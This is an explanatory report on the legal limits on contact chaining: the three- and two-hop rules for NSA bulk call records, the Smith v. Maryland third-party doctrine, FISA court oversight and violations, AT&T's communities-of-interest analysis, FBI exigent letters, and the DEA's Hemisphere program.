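# AI-driven network analysis and the legal limits on contact chaining

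## Contact chaining and the legal ideas behind its limits

Contact chaining is a method of finding people by following communication records outward from one identifier, usually a phone number. An investigator looks up every number that has exchanged calls with a suspect's number, then every number that has exchanged calls with those, and can continue as long as there are more records to follow. The method became a subject of public debate in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk for contact chaining.

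United States law limited contact chaining by capping the number of steps, or hops, an analyst could take along recorded contacts from a starting identifier, called the seed. The cap was three hops until 2014 and two afterwards. Agencies can now also connect people through data they buy and through software that estimates or scores relationships. How far the hop limit applies to these methods depends on what a hop measures and on legal ideas that predate all of them.

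### Call records as a graph

Telephone companies create a call detail record each time a customer completes a call, which they use for billing and to catch fraud. PCLOB (2014), a study of the NSA's bulk collection by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, lists what a record typically holds: the two numbers, the date and time, the duration, and sometimes technical details of how the network routed the call. The records don't include what anyone said, so they count as metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content. The definition Congress adopted in 2015, restated in the NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report*, also includes handset and SIM card identifiers but excludes subscribers' names and addresses. The government can still match a number to a person with a reverse directory or a subpoena.

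A collection of such records forms a mathematical graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each phone number is a node. Two nodes share an edge if the records contain at least one call between them, and the edge can carry the details of those calls. A node's degree is the number of other nodes it shares an edge with, and a node of very high degree is a hub. Breslow (2014), in *What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?*, gives T-Mobile's voicemail number and FedEx as examples. A path is a run of edges from one node to another, and the distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path. If *d*(*s*, *v*) is the distance from a seed *s* to a number *v*, a limit of *h* hops includes exactly the numbers with *d*(*s*, *v*) ≤ *h*.

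Suppose that Sam is the suspect, and that the records cover these eleven people.

| Person | Has calls on record with | Hop |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, the suspect | Ana, Ben, Carl | seed |
| Ana, Sam's sister | Sam, Carl, Dina | 1 |
| Ben, a car mechanic | Sam, Emil, Farah | 1 |
| Carl, Sam's former flatmate | Sam, Ana, Emil | 1 |
| Dina, Ana's colleague | Ana, Gus | 2 |
| Emil, Ben's customer | Ben, Carl | 2 |
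| Farah, Ben's customer | Ben, Hana | 2 |
| Gus, Dina's father | Dina | 3 |
| Hana, Farah's doctor | Farah, Ivan | 3 |
| Ivan, Hana's patient | Hana | 4 |
| Jude, Sam's next-door neighbor | nobody listed here | no path |

The analyst enters Sam's number and gets the numbers of Ana, Ben and Carl. According to *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* (2016), the agency's tool then fetched the contacts of each of these numbers in batches, and the analyst could set a time window to keep the results manageable. The second hop adds Dina, Emil and Farah, and the third adds Gus and Hana. Carl can also be reached in two hops through Ana, but only the shortest path counts, so Carl stays at hop one. Jude may talk to Sam in person every evening but won't appear in the results, because those conversations leave no phone records.

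A three-hop search exposes some of these people more than others. As PCLOB pointed out, it opens the complete calling records of the seed and everyone at hops one and two. Hana appears because Farah's records include a call to the doctor's number. The search does not open Hana's own records, so Ivan does not appear.

An analyst looking at this graph would probably notice Emil, who connects to Sam through both Ben and Carl. The National Academies' *Use Cases and Use Case Categories* describes the same reasoning in a hypothetical case about Somali pirates. The analyst displays the contacts of two known targets side by side, spots a third person in touch with both, and finds that this person also talks to other known pirates. The second hop can matter even with a single suspect. In a statement attached to a 2020 PCLOB report, board members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze imagined a suspect who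 calls an unknown go-between, who in turn calls a terrorist leader. The analyst would need the second hop to see that the unfamiliar number the suspect called was in contact with the leader.

Most contacts are of no such interest. The National Academies give a car mechanic, an IT help desk and an automated weather report as examples of contacts that analysts are likely to rule out. Removing Ben from the graph also removes Farah and Hana, whose only path to Sam runs through him. Emil stays at hop two because Carl also links him to Sam.

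### Four things that "under surveillance" can mean

All eleven people in the example could say that the government had them under surveillance, and they would mean different things by it.

- **Collected.** The agency holds a record of the person's calls. If the phone company hands over everything, this is true of everyone in the table, Ivan and Jude included.
- **Returned.** A search brings the record up. With a three-hop limit this happens to Sam and to the eight people from Ana to Hana.
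- **Read.** An analyst looks at the record. This might happen only to Sam and Emil.
- **Scored.** Software computes something about the person from the records, for instance how many short paths lead from that person to known suspects, and ranks or flags the result. A program can do this to records that no search has returned and no analyst has read.

Much of the dispute over the NSA program was about whether the intrusion occurs when the government collects records or when someone looks at them. The Obama administration's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2013) stressed that no person ever saw the vast majority of the records, and argued that this should weigh heavily in any constitutional balance. PCLOB accepted that most records went unseen but rejected the argument, because it believed that holding a nation's calling history already discourages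 sources from phoning journalists and members from phoning advocacy groups. The board's argument is stronger, because callers must decide whether to dial without knowing whether an analyst will later open the record.

Neither side said much about scoring. The National Academies conceded in a footnote that the algorithms for finding a target's alternate phone numbers and addresses examine the metadata of many innocent people. Department of Defense procedures (2014), which Attorney General Michael Mukasey signed during the Bush administration, provided that chaining and other metadata analysis do not count as "interception" or "selection" of communications. In an internal memo, the NSA (2013) welcomed the practical result, that analysts could run "large-scale graph analysis" without checking whether each node was foreign.

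### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people "against unreasonable searches and seizures" and sets the conditions for a warrant. It applies only where the government has searched or seized something, so its reach depends largely on what counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had attached a listening device to a public phone booth, courts have asked whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

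The leading case on phone records is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. She described a car to police, who traced it to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they had the phone company install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's phone, and police used this to get a warrant to search the house.

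By five votes to three, the Court held that the pen register was not a search. Callers know they must give the company a number to complete a call, and they see such numbers listed on their bills, so the majority doubted that anyone expects the numbers to stay secret. It added that such an expectation would not be reasonable, since a person who voluntarily hands information to a third party takes the risk that the third party will pass it on. The Court had reasoned the same way about bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and lawyers call the principle the third-party doctrine.

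Smith objected that automatic switches, unlike a human operator, store only what the company programs them to record, and that companies usually kept no record of local calls like his. The justices treated the switch as the modern counterpart of the operator and would not let constitutional protection vary with a company's billing practices. Smith therefore lost any claim to privacy in the numbers he dialed by exposing them to a machine. The later argument that bulk records do little harm until a person reads them is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because it rests on the intuition that exposure to a machine alone matters little.

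*Smith* concerned one line and one suspect, and it is harder to say whether it also covers the records of a whole country. The Obama administration argued that it does, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and gathering many people's records adds nothing to any one person's claim. PCLOB replied in 2014 that the scope and duration of the program were beyond anything the courts had faced. In 2020, when it considered second-hop records, PCLOB read *Smith* as depending on the nature of the records and not on their number, but two members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wrote in the same report that they had "serious doubts" that the program of that time was reasonable. The Supreme Court has returned to the doctrine for phone location data, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States*. As long as *Smith* governs call records, the Constitution sets no hop limit,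 so any limit has to come from a statute, a court order or the president.

### FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the test for a seed

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 in response to concern about electronic surveillance abuses. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts. At first the court approved warrants against individual targets. From 2004 it also approved whole collection programs, and from 2006 these included the NSA's bulk collection of call records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision on business records. The court works mostly in secret, and during the years of the bulk program it ordinarily heard only from the government.

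FISA left most surveillance abroad outside the court's reach. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence activities, governs that surveillance instead. In *Proposed Amendment to Department of Defense Procedures*, Kenneth Wainstein (2007) asked the Attorney General to approve, under that order, NSA analysis of metadata associated with people in the United States. The resulting procedures, which Mukasey signed, confine chaining to foreign intelligence purposes. They define it as finding the contacts of the seed, then the contacts of those contacts, "and so on", without specifying a number of hops. An analyst could therefore use the same technique under two sets of rules, with a limit on hops for records obtained through the FISA court and no limit for records the agency had gathered abroad.

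The FISA court's orders also limited which phone numbers could start a chain. One of twenty-two NSA officials had to find facts giving rise to "a reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the orders. This is a lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant. In PCLOB's example, the standard is met when one intelligence report links a person to a known suspect through emails in furtherance of terrorist activity and another supplies a phone number believed to be that person's. If an American probably used the number, the suspicion could not rest only on activities protected by the First Amendment, such as attending a rally or a mosque.

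The seed test and the hop limit depend on each other. If appearing in a chain were enough to make a number suspicious, an analyst could turn every result into a new seed and extend the search across the country, three hops at a time. Lawyers at the NSA (2008) ruled out most of this. They advised that where suspicion rested on contact alone, the contact had to be direct, and the person at the other end had to be more likely than not a member or agent of the group. Ana could become a seed based on her calls with Sam if the evidence against Sam met that standard. Dina could not, unless the agency first had comparable evidence against Ana.

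### Why hops

Hops are attractive as a legal unit because a number such as two can't be stretched the way the word "relevant" was. Section 215 let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the FISA court accepted that every American's call records were relevant because finding the few useful ones required having them all. In 2015 a federal appeals court called that reading unprecedented, but it had already stood for nine years.

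In its report on the USA FREEDOM Act, the House Judiciary Committee (2015) described the rules that President Obama had announced the year before as a procedural limit, which required court approval of each seed, and a substantive limit of two hops. The committee defined a hop as a connection between two telephone numbers.

A hop count is also easy to check. Two auditors with the same seed and records will both find that Hana's number is three hops away. According to an NSA (2005) summary of one court order, the order permitted chaining to a third tier of contacts and required the system to log the user, the time and the request whenever anyone opened the data. Software can apply the same count in advance, and the NSA's software was designed to refuse any step past the third hop. However, PCLOB found that the court's orders required an auditable record when an analyst queried the database,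 but not when an analyst returned to the results of an earlier approved query.

### Three assumptions of a hop rule

A hop rule assumes that the chain starts from a suspected seed, that its links are recorded contacts, and that the data are covered by an order that can include conditions.

When a search starts from a suspected seed, somebody is already under suspicion, for reasons an official can write down and a reviewer can read. Everyone else in the results is there because of a connection to that seed. The NSA told PCLOB that it ran no pattern-based searches of the Section 215 records, and that every search started from a specific number or other selection term.

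The links are events that a phone company logged. *HJC's USA F-ReDux Report Narrows Language on Call Detail Records*, by emptywheel, quotes the House committee's limits on what counts as a link. Two people are not a hop apart just because one has the other in a contact list, their devices use the same wireless router, their calling patterns are similar, or their phones have been near each other. The committee explained that carriers do not keep such information in the normal course of business, and that the statutory definition of a call detail record excludes it anyway.

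A court controls the data through its order. The FISA court ordered phone companies to supply their records to the NSA and set the rules for using them. These rules covered who had access, how a search could begin and how far it could go, and they required the agency to delete records after five years unless a query had returned them. The government had to apply to renew the order about every ninety days. In 2009, after the government reported violations of these rules, the court took over the approval of searches from NSA officials for several months.

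## The NSA's bulk call records and the three-hop rule, 2001 to 2013

The NSA collected Americans' call records in bulk for more than four years before any court set conditions on the practice. In October 2001 President George W. Bush signed a highly classified authorization for the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind. The authorization let the agency intercept the contents of certain international communications and collect phone and internet metadata in bulk, all without court orders. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), Bush renewed the authorization every thirty to sixty days, each time finding that the emergency created by the September 11 attacks continued.

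The domestic phone records went into MAINWAY, the NSA's central system for contact chaining. *Section 215 bulk telephone records and the MAINWAY database* (2016) drew this conclusion from leaked and declassified documents, and found that MAINWAY also held metadata from overseas. The presidential authorizations set no limit on hops, but *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* reports that analysts saw no use in going past two.

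### From the president to the FISA court

The FISA court began overseeing the bulk collection of internet metadata before it oversaw the collection of call records. Justice Department lawyers had come to doubt the legal basis for parts of the program, and in March 2004 Bush stopped the internet collection. That July, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the FISA court let the NSA resume it under FISA's pen register provisions. Her opinion introduced the broad reading of "relevant" that the court later applied to call records, but her order allowed chaining only to two hops.

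The government asked the FISA court to compel the phone companies to hand over call records because the companies had grown nervous about doing so on the president's authority alone. In December 2005 the *New York Times* had revealed that the NSA was intercepting calls and emails without warrants, and by early 2006 reporters at *USA Today* were looking into the call records. On May 24, 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order under Section 215, with no opinion explaining it. The court published its first explanation in August 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Congress had renewed Section 215 only two months before Howard's order. During the long public debate over how far the provision should reach, nobody mentioned that the government planned to use it this way.

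The government asked for three hops this time. Its lawyers explained that email includes a great deal of spam, whereas a telephone "does not lend itself to simultaneous contact with large numbers of individuals". That is true of most people's phones but not of a hub such as a voicemail service, and NSA technicians had to remove high-volume numbers from the data separately. The agency used the third hop less than the order allowed. In a 2007 training presentation, reproduced in *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records*, it told counterterrorism analysts to stop at two hops, and by 2011 they needed a manager's approval to go to three.

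Howard's order set most of the other conditions that later defined the program. The NSA had to keep the records on its own secure network, restrict access to authorized analysts, log every access and destroy the records after five years. Only seven officials could approve a seed, a number that later rose to twenty-two, and the agency's lawyers had to review any seed that an American probably used. By 2013 the orders also required training for everyone who handled the records or the results. Officials from the Justice Department and the NSA also had to review a sample of the written justifications for seeds about every ninety days.

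### The alert list

At an NSA briefing in January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that the agency had been breaking these rules every day since they took effect. Before the court had any role in the program, the NSA had created an "alert list" of phone numbers of interest to its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared each day's incoming call records with the list and alerted analysts to any match. According to Judge Reggie Walton's *Order* of March 2, 2009, for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list on January 15, or about 11 percent, had met the suspicion standard.

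The court did not know this because the NSA had told it otherwise. In its first report, in August 2006, the agency said that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It gave similar descriptions until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first one had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The agency later explained that some of its staff thought the court's restrictions covered only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the database. Walton replied that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so such a reading would make the suspicion standard optional.

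The alerts probably did less harm than one might infer from those figures. A match did not start a chain from an unapproved number. The NSA reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the records since 2006 and found none that came from a query on an unapproved number. But a hop limit could not have prevented the violation, because the software looked only for direct contacts. The only rule against it was the seed test, which the NSA had decided did not apply to a computer's first pass over the data.

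Walton's order lists other violations. Over five days in April 2008, thirty-one analysts used 2,373 foreign numbers to search the call records without realizing it. After the NSA retrained the analysts and changed the software, two analysts ran another 280 unapproved foreign numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. Another tool checked the records without approved seeds from May 2006 until February 2009. Walton concluded that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively" and wrote that the court no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply.

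Walton still let the collection continue, citing the government's sworn statements that national security depended on it. For six months the NSA needed the court's approval for each seed. In September 2009, after the agency had reviewed its systems from end to end, Walton let it approve seeds itself again, under more detailed rules. PCLOB found no evidence of deliberate abuse, and most of the violations reported over the next four years were isolated mistakes. In the two larger cases, the agency found nearly 3,000 files of call records that it should already have destroyed, and one phone company sent it customers' credit card numbers for months.

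### How an analyst ran a search

*How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* and PCLOB together describe how an NSA analyst would have searched from Sam's number after the 2009 changes.

1. The analyst, one of about 125 with access to the domestic records, proposes Sam's number as a seed. The lead may come from the analyst's own work, from another agency or from an alert about new records.
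2. One of the twenty-two officials decides whether the written evidence meets the suspicion standard. If Sam is a U.S. person, the agency's lawyers review it too. Approval lasts a year, or six months for a U.S. person.
3. The analyst enters the number. A control installed in February 2009, called Emphatic Access Restriction, checks whether it has approval and returns an error message if not.
4. The software returns Ana, Ben and Carl. The analyst can then ask for the second hop and, with a manager's permission, the third. Unless the analyst chooses otherwise, the results mix the domestic records with foreign ones that go back to late 1998.
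5. The analyst opens the individual call records, which sit in a separate database, to see who called whom, when and for how long. The results carry no names, so the analyst compares the numbers with watch lists and other intelligence.
6. If something looks important, the NSA can send a report to the FBI or another agency. When the report contains information about a U.S. person, one of five senior officials must first find that it relates to counterterrorism and that the reader needs it to understand the intelligence.

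The NSA searched from fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, 423 in 2013 and 161 in 2014. In the first three years under the court's supervision, it sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. These figures are small for a database that covered most of the country, and the government relied on them heavily to defend the program. But they count only the seeds and the phone numbers reported to other agencies, not everyone whose records the searches returned.

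### The corporate store

In 2012 the FISA court allowed the NSA to automate contact chaining. Under the new procedure, the database would periodically trace contacts out to three hops from every approved seed, without a request from an analyst, and store all the results in a repository called the corporate store.

The seed test no longer applied inside the store. Analysts could search it with any number, as long as they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose, and could apply the "full range" of the agency's analytic techniques to its contents. They could enter Dina's number and see her call records, although a call to Ana would not have been enough to make Dina a seed.

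PCLOB estimated that the store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. It assumed 300 seeds a year and 75 new contacts for each number at every hop, with no overlap between the seeds' networks. A store of that size probably never existed, so the estimate is best read as the scale of what the court had approved. emptywheel's *Omaha! Omaha! The Alert That Won't Alert* (2014) quotes a footnote in which the FISA court recorded that the NSA "has not implemented" the automated process and would not be technically able to during the authorization then in effect. emptywheel's *NSA Tried to Roll Out Its Automated Query Program* contrasts this with PCLOB's account, which describes the process as if it were already running.

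Analysts did not need the automation to search results again. They could save the results of a manual query, search them with unapproved terms and combine them with data from other programs. Just Security noted that some of the court's restrictions seemed to cover only the master database, not the results taken from it. The three-hop rule determined which records could leave the master database but did not limit what analysts did with them afterwards.

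The NSA's statement that it ran no pattern-based searches covered only the bulk records. For query results, PCLOB noted that the court permitted methods other than chaining from a single number, so an analyst could look for suspicious calling patterns among people within three hops of a seed. Some readers of the declassified documents, including emptywheel, have suspected that the NSA analyzed patterns in the bulk records too, because the government often blacked out the words right after "contact chaining". *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* argues that the missing words could just as well name the targets, and found nothing to contradict the NSA's denial.

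### MAINWAY's contact maps and the SPCMA rules

Analysts got contact chains quickly, partly because MAINWAY seems to have prepared much of each chain beforehand. It stored the contacts that the query tool fetched in batches, while the separate database held the details of each call. Another tool reported how many different contacts a number had, how many calls it had been part of, and when the NSA had first and last seen it. This suggests that the system kept an up-to-date summary of who had been in touch with whom, even when no one was running a query.

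It is less clear how far the NSA computed longer chains in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Creates Detailed Graphical Analyses that Include Americans' Metadata*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes plans for a system that could take in 20 billion records a day and make them available to analysts within an hour. In WORLD's *Social secrets*, William Binney, a former NSA employee, says the agency has social graphs of the entire U.S. population, but he left in October 2001, so his claim is weak evidence about later years. Computing contacts in advance matters for the hop rule even without longer chains. If the software kept a contact list ready for every number that might come up, it had already processed the calls of people whom no seed would ever lead to. This is consistent with the NSA's statement that every search began with a specific number, because the processing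 happened before the search.

The foreign records in MAINWAY came under Executive Order 12333, so analysts needed no approved seed and had no hop limit. According to Wainstein's 2007 memo, the agency's practice was to stop a chain when it reached a number or address that a U.S. person seemed to be using. The Special Procedures governing Communications Metadata Analysis (SPCMA), which Mukasey signed in 2008, then let analysts chain from or through a U.S. person's identifier in metadata the agency already held.

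The NSA took some time to make full use of them. According to WORLD, agency officials decided in November 2010 that mapping social networks this way was lawful under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, and the FISA court did not review the change. The agency welcomed "large-scale graph analysis" in the internal memo of January 2011. The query screen soon had a box for SPCMA beside the one for the court-supervised records.

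The NSA could not deliberately collect Americans' data abroad, but it picked some up whenever they communicated with foreigners it was monitoring. If Ana had called such a person overseas and the agency had collected the record there, an analyst could have chained from Ana's number through the foreign data without approval from any of the twenty-two officials. The three-hop rule therefore gave the most protection to people whose calls stayed inside the United States, and rather little to those with family or business abroad.

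### What the program achieved and whether it was legal

The government argued that bulk records let it search faster, further back in time and across all the phone companies. It could retrieve a suspect's contacts almost at once, where a subpoena might take days. The NSA kept five years of records, while regulations required companies to keep theirs for only eighteen months. In its 2013 white paper, the Obama administration also repeated that the searches would not work without a large pool of records.

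PCLOB accepted that these capabilities were real and gave its own example. In it, a target often calls three numbers. Two of them also call each other, always around the time one of them has been in contact with the target, while the third has no link to the others. The target's own records would not show this, so investigators who saw only the first hop might never single out those two numbers.

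PCLOB then asked what the capabilities had produced. Intelligence officials had listed fifty-four counterterrorism successes, twelve of which involved Section 215. The board studied the classified material on all twelve and sorted them by what the call records had contributed. Some cases belong in more than one row.

| What the call records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no U.S. contacts | 5 |
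| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Gave investigators quick leads in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails that Najibullah Zazi sent to an al Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The only concrete result from the call records was a previously unknown phone number for one of Zazi's associates, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI had already connected to the plot.

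The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that it had found an indirect connection between Moalin's number and a Somali number associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and a jury later convicted Moalin and three others of sending the group money. Because the connection was indirect, the case is the best public evidence for looking past the first hop. PCLOB doubted that the case justified bulk collection, since the NSA was already tracking the Somali number and the San Diego number had come up in other FBI investigations.

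The board concluded by three votes to two that the program had shown minimal value and should end. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand thought the program's main benefit was having the records available when the next large plot appeared, and cited the FBI director's testimony that such data would have offered an opportunity to prevent the September 11 attacks. Cook objected that the majority focused too much on stopping individual attacks. She thought a tool also has value if it helps investigators set priorities, check other intelligence or gain some "peace of mind".

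Cook's point is fair, but the majority had counted such benefits, and they make up most of the table. Brand's argument is harder to answer, because seven years without a decisive case cannot prove that one would never come. The urgent cases are the closest available test of it. The NSA quickly passed numbers to the FBI in four of them, but this did not help disrupt an attack in any of the four. Walton had raised the same question in 2009. The government could then point to three preliminary FBI investigations after almost three years, which he did not find particularly significant.

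The members also disagreed about the law. The majority found that Section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA obtained them. Treating every call in the country as relevant made the word meaningless. The orders made companies hand over new records each day, but the statute covered only records they already had. The statute also let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The majority added that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act prohibited the companies from sharing the records in response to such orders.

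Cook considered the government's reading permissible and pointed out that at least fifteen federal judges had authorized the program. Brand wanted to leave the question to the courts and thought it unfair to tell officials, years later, that they had been acting unlawfully. In 2015, an appeals court agreed with the majority about relevance. By then President Obama had cut the limit to two hops, a change both dissenters had supported.

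## Phone-record analysis by AT&T for police and the FBI, 1998 to 2026

AT&T was analyzing its customers' contacts before the NSA began collecting call records in bulk. In the late 1990s its researchers wrote a programming language called Hancock to condense each customer's calls into a short profile and keep it up to date. Bonachea, Fisher and colleagues report in *Hancock* that AT&T used these profiles to detect fraud and target marketing. The FBI and the police later asked phone companies for similar analysis, and the FISA court's seed test and three-hop limit did not apply to those requests.

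### How the communities-of-interest method works

AT&T's network had hundreds of millions of phone numbers, too many for the company to keep a complete graph of who called whom. In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) proposed instead storing a small graph for each number, made up of the numbers it had most contact with. They called this the number's community of interest. The software could enlarge it by adding the strongest contacts of those contacts.

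Each contact has a weight, which the software updates once a day. If *x*ₜ is the amount of calling between two numbers on day *t*, measured in calls or minutes, the new weight is

*w*ₜ = *θ* *w*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *θ*) *x*ₜ

The parameter *θ* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly old calls lose weight. At 0.85, the weights reflect roughly the past month. If two people talk for 20 minutes one day and never again, the call adds 0.15 × 20 = 3 to the weight. A week later slightly less than 1 of that remains, and after thirty days only about 0.02. The software calculates the new weights from yesterday's weights and today's calls, so it never has to reread old records.

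It then keeps the nine strongest outgoing and nine strongest incoming contacts, and combines the rest under "other". Cortes and colleagues chose nine because most residential long-distance accounts had nine or fewer contacts. Dropping the weakest contacts also removes most wrong numbers.

AT&T wanted to catch customers who ran up bills, lost their service and came back under a stolen name. The name and address on the new account did not reveal who the person was, but that person would probably still call the same people. The software therefore compared the community of each new account with those of about a thousand accounts recently closed for fraud. With tens of thousands of new accounts a day, this required tens of millions of daily comparisons.

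A simple way to compare two contact lists *A* and *B* is the Dice score, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common:

*D*(*A*, *B*) = 2 × (number of contacts in both lists) ÷ (contacts in *A* + contacts in *B*)

Suppose the software keeps the top ten contacts for each phone, and that Max, a drug dealer, throws one phone away and buys another. His sister gets a new phone the same week. The table shows which of the old phone's contacts are also in each new phone's top ten.

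| Top ten contacts of Max's old phone | Max's new phone | Sister's new phone |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | yes | yes |
| Father | yes | yes |
| Aunt | no | yes |
| Partner | yes | no |
| Supplier | yes | no |
| First customer | yes | no |
| Second customer | yes | no |
| Third customer | no | no |
| Voicemail service | yes | yes |
| Pizza chain | yes | yes |

Max's new phone shares eight contacts with the old one and scores 2 × 8 ÷ 20 = 0.8. The sister's phone shares five and scores 0.5. The voicemail service and the pizza chain are hubs, which thousands of unrelated people call. Cortes and colleagues gave such numbers little weight, because a shared contact is most informative when few other people call it. Without the two hubs, each list has eight contacts, and the scores become 0.75 for Max's new phone and 0.375 for the sister's. The score for a stranger's phone that shared only the hubs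 would fall from 0.2 to zero.

Max's old and new phones never called each other. The match between them is an inferred link, a connection that software estimates from patterns. The two phones are also two hops apart, for instance through Max's mother, but the phones of everyone else who calls her are also two hops from the old phone, so the software uses the score to choose one of them.

Hill, Agarwal and colleagues (2005), in *Building an Effective Representation for Dynamic Networks*, tested the matching on 412 pairs of accounts that AT&T's system had flagged, taken in one week of November 2004. Fraud investigators concluded that 217 of the new accounts, or 53 percent, were fraudulent. Better settings and a score that took account of the weights separated the fraudulent accounts from the others more cleanly. In the researchers' experience, adding contacts more than one hop away had provided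 very little extra information.

A 53 percent success rate is useful to a fraud department, which can check each case and leave honest customers alone, but it is a weaker reason for the police to investigate someone. AT&T also ranked new accounts solely by how many known fraudsters were in their communities. Among 105 cases that Cortes and colleagues sent to investigators, accounts with more such contacts were more likely to be fraudulent.

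### The FBI's "community of interest" requests

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI brought a phone company's fraud analyst into its New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that the arrangement later grew, and that from 2003 employees of three phone companies worked in an FBI headquarters unit and searched their companies' databases on request. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

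The unit often used "exigent letters", which cited an emergency and promised that a subpoena was on its way. It issued at least 722 of them between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters were sent when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

Some requests went beyond the records of the listed numbers. *F.B.I. Data Mining Reached Beyond Initial Targets* (Lichtblau, 2007) quoted an August 2005 letter that also asked for "a community of interest" for each number. Nearly identical wording appeared a dozen times in six months of FBI records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

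Fine's office found such requests in at least 52 exigent letters, which had no basis in law, and in more than 250 national security letters and 350 grand jury subpoenas. A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval by certifying that the records are relevant to a national security investigation. Agents did not consistently check whether the additional numbers were relevant, and often just attached a standard page that included the request.

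The reach of the requests is unclear. Fine could not discuss the details in public, and the FBI declined to say what data it had received. An official told Lichtblau that the data was limited to people "once removed" from the target. This could mean the target's direct contacts, whom ordinary call records would show anyway. But Lichtblau wrote that the companies analyzed the calls of a suspect's associates, which would have exposed people two hops away.

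Fine did not name the companies either. AT&T was probably one of the suppliers, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The wording of the requests matches the AT&T research, and *AT&T Invents Programming Language for Mass Surveillance* (Singel, 2007) reported that the company was drawing up communities of interest from tens of millions of call records a night. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who had worked at AT&T, told Lichtblau that phone companies could easily supply such analysis because they already did it for their own business.

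The FBI replied that it had used the requests infrequently and had stopped using them until it had a policy for overseeing them. More than 600 documents contained such a request, but calling them infrequent is defensible because the bureau was making tens of thousands of records requests a year. Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the American Civil Liberties Union, raised the more serious objection that someone outside the FBI was deciding who was relevant to the investigation. An auditor can check whether a number is two hops from a seed, but would need to know the company's settings to check whether it belongs in a community of interest.

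The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007 and later moved the phone companies out of its offices. It also deleted the records of nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers it had reviewed.

### Hemisphere

In 2007, the year the FBI stopped using exigent letters, AT&T began offering call analysis to drug investigators through a program called Hemisphere. The company developed the service on its own initiative, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), which calls AT&T "Provider B". The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy paid for AT&T analysts to work at three regional centers.

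The public learned of Hemisphere in September 2013. According to EFF, a citizen activist in Seattle discovered the program by chance. Techdirt's *FOIA Litigation Win Frees Up A Little More Info* explains that the government had accidentally released documents about it in response to a records request on another subject. The documents included *Los Angeles Hemisphere*, a set of training slides from 2013. According to the slides, the database grew by four billion call records a day and included long-distance and international calls going back to 1987. It covered any call that passed through an AT&T switch, even if the caller used another company. The NSA, by comparison, had to delete its call records after five years.

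An investigator could search all this with an administrative subpoena. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the program's largest user, issues these itself, without a court, for records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. A request went through roughly these steps:

1. The investigator fills in a subpoena template with the target's phone number and the case number, and a DEA manager in the field approves it.
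2. An attached form specifies a basic or an advanced search.
3. An AT&T analyst searches the database and emails the results, sometimes within an hour.
4. The investigator picks out the useful numbers and subpoenas their complete records from the phone companies that serve them.

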